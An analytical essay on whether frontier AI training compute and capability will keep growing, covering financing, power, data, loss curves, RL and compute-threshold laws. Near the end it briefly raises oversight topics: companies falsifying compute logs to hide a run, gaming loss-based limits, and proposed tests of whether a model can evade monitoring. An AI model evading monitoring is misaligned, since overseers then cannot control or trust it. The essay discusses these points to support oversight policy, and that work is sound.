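*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argued earlier that growth in training compute would slow because of its cost. The computing power of the leading training system grew about 3.55× a year from GPT-4's hardware in 2022 to Abilene's in 2026, mostly because developers spent more. Nesov estimated that the cost of such a system was growing 2.35× a year. At that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and he thought spending $770 billion would be impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

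Once spending stops growing, computing power grows only as fast as chips improve at a given price, which Nesov puts at 1.4× a year. The systems of 2028 would have about 2,000 times the computing power of the system that trained GPT-4. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take about 22 years.

Readers objected that chip designers' profits would shrink as demand growth slowed, making systems cheaper. Nesov replied that these profits are at most about 60% of a system's cost, so removing them entirely would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years. Another reader expected factories to keep adding capacity and estimated later growth at 1.56× a year, which shortens the wait to 17 years but is still a severe slowdown.

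Nesov expected Abilene to cost between $22 billion and $28 billion, and Epoch AI estimates about $31 billion for the site's eight buildings. His figure for 2028 looks less likely. Epoch AI estimates $78 billion for all nine of Hyperion's buildings, which Meta isn't due to finish until the end of 2029. Spending on the largest single site is growing more slowly than he assumed, though a developer could still combine several sites into one system.

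The Information has described capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that almost $7 trillion of investment would be needed by 2030. It made this claim in an introduction to a panel of cloud executives, who have an obvious interest in the subject.

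Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives better evidence for the opposite view, at least in the short term. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's own building program, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centers for the same program.

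Investors relied on Broadcom and Google as well as Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover up to a reported $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centers' rent. The largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without its support pays 8.5%, partly because the lenders of that $4.5 billion are also repaid last.

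Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way through 2028. At the price of the first deal, that could require up to about $690 billion. Broadcom could afford to guarantee $30 billion of debt, but it is much less clear that it could guarantee twenty times as much. A shortage of financing could well limit the training runs of 2029, but it probably won't prevent those of 2027, because developers have already ordered most of the hardware for them.

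### Power and data

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects memory and chip production to be tighter limits than power by 2030. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him, he thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, so he doesn't expect power to be a lasting limit there.

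A country can have enough power in total while one site has too little. Hyperion, for example, is delayed because the gas plants for its buildings aren't ready. For training runs, the power available at a single site matters more than the national total, because a developer that can't get several gigawatts in one place has to split the run across sites. Power shortages are therefore more likely to hold back pretraining than RL, most of which can run at many smaller sites.

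Text is a more specific problem for pretraining. At Nesov's revised ratio of 60 training tokens per active parameter, runs of different sizes would need the following:

| Training compute | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.0 trillion | 120 trillion |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.7 trillion | 220 trillion |
| 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7.5 trillion | 450 trillion |

Nesov assumes that a developer has about 200 trillion tokens of unique data, perhaps half of it text. That would be enough for the run he expects from Anthropic, but not for the larger ones.

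A developer can train on the same data more than once. Nesov cites experiments in which training on the same text up to about five times worked nearly as well as using new text each time, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. If that holds, even the largest run in the table has enough data, since it would use each token only a little more than twice. One reader pointed out that the experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens. A much larger collection already contains many differently worded explanations of most things, so repeating it may help less.

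Reinforcement learning (RL) is less limited by the supply of text, because the model produces its own attempts and needs new tasks instead. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop any developer's training runs in 2027. In 2028 it may lead developers to put more of their compute into RL and less into a single very large pretraining run.

### How a much larger run could happen suddenly

Developers already have many times more chips than their training runs need, so a sudden jump in training compute wouldn't require a new data center. A developer could stop other work and use those chips to train one model.

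OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2026 is probably around 6 million H100e. If half of it goes to R&D, as in 2025, and OpenAI used all of that half for a single 100-day run, the run would take about 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP at 16 bits, or twenty times as much as Grok 4. The trend of fivefold growth a year predicts roughly that much for a model released in June 2027. But if no run since Grok 4 has used more compute, the largest runs have grown only 3.1× a year since GPT-3. Extending that slower trend to June 2027 gives 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI's run would be a clear step change at 11 times that amount.

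OpenAI would have to halt nearly all its experiments for more than three months, and its chips span several generations and are spread over many sites. A run on a third of the R&D chips seems more plausible. It would use 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, still almost four times the level of the slower trend.

Taking chips away from customers would be more expensive. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a developer that moved these chips into training would lose sales immediately. If OpenAI moved a fifth of its serving chips into the run described above, the run would grow by only 20%. Using chips that stand idle when fewer people are using the models would cost almost nothing, but these chips suit RL better than pretraining, which needs the same chips without interruption for weeks.

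Rented capacity can also move between companies quickly. After March 2027, SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic with 90 days' notice. If it took back the chips that Anthropic and Google rent at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI could go from about half a million H100e at the site to 1.8 million within months. A 100-day training run on all 1.8 million would use 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, twelve times as much as Grok 4. This is unlikely unless SpaceXAI badly wants to train a particular model or the tenants choose to leave, because SpaceX would lose more than $3 billion a month in rent.

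Outsiders would probably not notice such a run while it was happening, since satellite images show buildings and cooling units but not what the chips are doing. Records of how developers divide their compute would show more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing this breakdown and gave a first snapshot of its own. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log the chip-hours, model and purpose of every job. In their invented example of a developer that isn't holding back, research on new capabilities takes 66% of all compute. They warn that simple logs would be too easy to falsify if companies had a reason to hide a run, so they propose further audits that they think could keep the error to about 6%.

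## Whether steady growth in compute brings steady growth in capability

People often turn a forecast of training runs into a forecast of what the resulting models will be able to do. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute.
2. Training compute grows steadily.

Therefore the next models will be better than today's by a steady, predictable amount.

Steady growth in training compute is already in doubt, since no known run has used more compute than Grok 4 in the 17 months since its release. When a developer trains models of different sizes with the same methods, pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute rises. But developers keep changing their methods, and a model with a lower loss isn't always more capable. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough data to show how much each of these matters.

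### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 2.30 if it is 10%. The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test set.

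*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports this number for 13 of the company's pretrained models and one unreleased model. The test set was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The values below are from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026).

| Date | Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
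| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 0.902 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 |

If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47%.

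*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range for it is roughly four to ten.

Part of this could be an artifact. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on all the tokens in a passage total 90. The average loss is 0.90 if the tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and about 0.95 if it cuts it into 95, although the predictions are equally good. A switch to longer tokens could have hidden some progress in 2024, but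 it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. thezvi doubts that this accounts for the shape of the curve, and it would be odd for a measurement error to push six releases in a row in the same direction.

### Why the loss fell faster

Replying to METR in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

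The data fit this account fairly well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of 33 months, loss fell by only 0.025. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, but OpenAI went back to smaller models, and for a year none of its releases beat GPT-4.5's loss. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold over roughly the same period. If gw is right, quite smooth growth in the fleet led to a sharp bend in the loss curve.

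Pachocki similarly attributes most of the speedup to long-term investment in research and compute, and only part of it to automation. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's pretraining staff said humans came up with all the important ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but some said Codex, the company's coding agent, had contributed key insights to GPT-6.2 Astra. More than 80% of the fall in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already happened by GPT-6 Astra, so AI's ideas can't have caused most of it. AI may still have helped by writing code and running experiments.

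OpenAI published its losses by date, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would test the first premise directly.

### Anthropic's curve

Two weeks after Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses. According to 机器之心, they fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

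Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its models are three times as good at prediction. Changing a company's units would multiply the slopes before and after a bend by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. Comparing shapes still has limits, because OpenAI tests its models only on code. Putting more code into the training data could therefore lower its curve without improving the model much at anything else.

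Anthropic's curve bends much less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. After that, even measured to the best unreleased model, it fell by only 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had never gone flat.

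### When loss and capability part ways

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), OpenAI's models did not start improving several times faster in early 2026. They should have if lower loss meant proportionally higher capability.

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score. It relies on a statistical model in which the chance that an AI model succeeds at a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty:

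chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The factor a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits abilities and difficulties together, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no natural unit, so going from 130 to 140 may not be as big an improvement as going from 170 to 180.

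Kaplan presented the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this version includes more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
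| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Best unreleased Claude | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the scores favor Claude somewhat.)

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The main difference is reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A model that predicts well will be at least fairly capable, but it isn't possible to tell from its loss how much later training can add.

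Measured by points gained per month, OpenAI's models improved faster when pretraining was making little progress. In the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 2.0 points a month while the loss hardly changed. In the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by only 1.4 points a month, although the loss fell by 0.141.

### What reinforcement learning adds

At first, RL gave large gains for little compute. In a joint post with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which it believed OpenAI had made by training GPT-4o further. OpenAI lists the two models as a single point in the new loss data, which supports this. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a standard maths benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as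 pretraining GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pretraining instead.

o1 also does more computing per answer, so training isn't responsible for the whole gain. A Chinese example isolates the effect better. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got 10% on a maths competition when its RL began and 71% after 8,000 steps, with RL compute equal to about a fifth of pretraining.

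Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability to look for this effect across the industry. On three of them, including the ECI and METR's measure of task length, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. These three measures consist largely of programming and maths, where software can check answers and RL works best. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

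So capability began rising faster in 2024 without a matching fall in loss, and when loss began falling faster in 2026, capability did not speed up to match. Techkoll summarizes a single explanation that METR's researchers have proposed for both. A model's score depends on how well it predicts text and how well it uses a long answer, for instance to try several approaches or check its work. The ECI and METR's own index (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) let models write as much as they like, so improvement in either ability raises the score. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of long answers until 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, the index could rise steadily.

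METR published this idea in a research note that had less review than its reports, and it is flexible enough to fit almost any curve. But it does imply that scores should have risen faster in 2026 when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has reported that models with lower loss can solve more problems this way, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't show when the improvement sped up.

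### Anthropic's speedup

Anthropic's index scores have also accelerated, and METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. One of several other possible explanations is that AI is now doing a useful share of the company's research.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may simply have started using RL on a large scale later than OpenAI. But timing alone can't rule out that the two speedups had different causes.

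dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores with different trend lines. The scores fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mythos models are probably larger than the earlier Opus ones, so on this reading extra compute may account for the jump, but not for the steeper line after it. METR couldn't publish most of the data behind the graph, which makes it hard for outsiders to choose between these accounts.

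### How much comes from better methods

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would fall almost 13-fold in the 17 months after Grok 4's release, so a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 would match a run of Grok 4's size that used mid-2025 methods. This makes it more plausible that a leading model could be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

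"Effective compute" is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. Its growth is the growth in compute multiplied by the improvement in methods. The left column below lists three possible growth rates for the compute used in the largest runs, and the other columns show the growth in effective compute using Epoch AI's threefold estimate for methods and the sixfold estimate.

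| Growth in the largest runs | Effective compute if methods improve 3× a year | If methods improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year (the trend since 2020) | 15× | 30× |
| 3.1× a year (if no run has beaten Grok 4) | 9× | 19× |
| No growth | 3× | 6× |

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as it roughly does when methods are fixed, completely ending the growth of training runs would slow progress to between 41% and 53% of its previous pace. Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP.

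One good reason not to dismiss compute is that some methods bring large gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If developers discover the method while runs are small and researchers measure its value after runs have grown, the researchers will count some of the benefit of extra compute as algorithmic progress.

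How much this matters depends on how long the developer waits between measurements. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the methods seem to have improved 3.3-fold. But at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods do only as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold improvement. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so the error is small, but it could be large over several years and a thousandfold increase in compute.

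The other reason is that developers need compute to find better methods. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and much of the rest went to experiments. Capability may therefore follow the size of a developer's fleet more closely than the size of its largest run, whereas Kaplan's claim is only about single runs. But extra research compute doesn't produce better models on a predictable schedule. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, and most of the improvement in its loss came the following year.

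### What this does to forecasts

Forecasting capability from training compute also requires guessing the rate of algorithmic progress. Even if we knew exactly how much compute the next two years' training runs would use, effective compute would be uncertain by a factor of four if algorithmic progress could be anywhere from threefold to sixfold a year. A new training method like the RL of 2024 could make the error much larger.

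Loss (log-perplexity) reflects improvements in pretraining methods, but its recent trends are too unstable to help much with forecasting. Pachocki expects considerably more transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68–0.70, though he can't say which. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. Loss would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the rate since February 2026, but in 17 months at the earlier rate.

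Particular abilities can also appear suddenly even when the underlying progress is smooth. If a is 0.2 for some task in the formula behind the ECI, a model 10 points below the task's difficulty succeeds 12% of the time, and one 10 points above it succeeds 88% of the time. That 20-point difference equals the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Pachocki describes something similar in OpenAI's internal tests on unsolved maths problems, where breakthroughs began to come one after another once the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

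### Laws with a compute threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models subject to safety requirements, according to 机器之心. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below that threshold, the definition excludes some of the most capable models in the world.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. That would cover many more of today's models, but it would also become less effective as methods improve. If methods become six times as efficient each year, in 15 months a developer could do with 10^25 FLOP what takes 10^26 today. At threefold a year, it would take 25 months.

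The total also depends on what the law counts. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), usually only the small model's run counts towards the threshold. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Compute used to generate training text with another model may also go uncounted. For Microsoft's phi-4, this compute equalled about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act counts it, while the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order did not.

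Epoch AI nevertheless sees advantages in compute thresholds. Before training begins, developers know roughly how much compute they will use. Auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it means much the same at every company. A regulator could use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, and rely on tests for everything else.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they are better at monitoring their models. Such limits would account for better pretraining methods, but a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the finished product any worse, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. He would combine loss with capability scores after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring,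 and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Epoch AI also suggests regulating the company instead of the model. A threshold based on a developer's total R&D compute would cover Anthropic however small its individual runs were, and a developer couldn't avoid it by using distillation. But it wouldn't help a regulator decide which of the company's models to test first.
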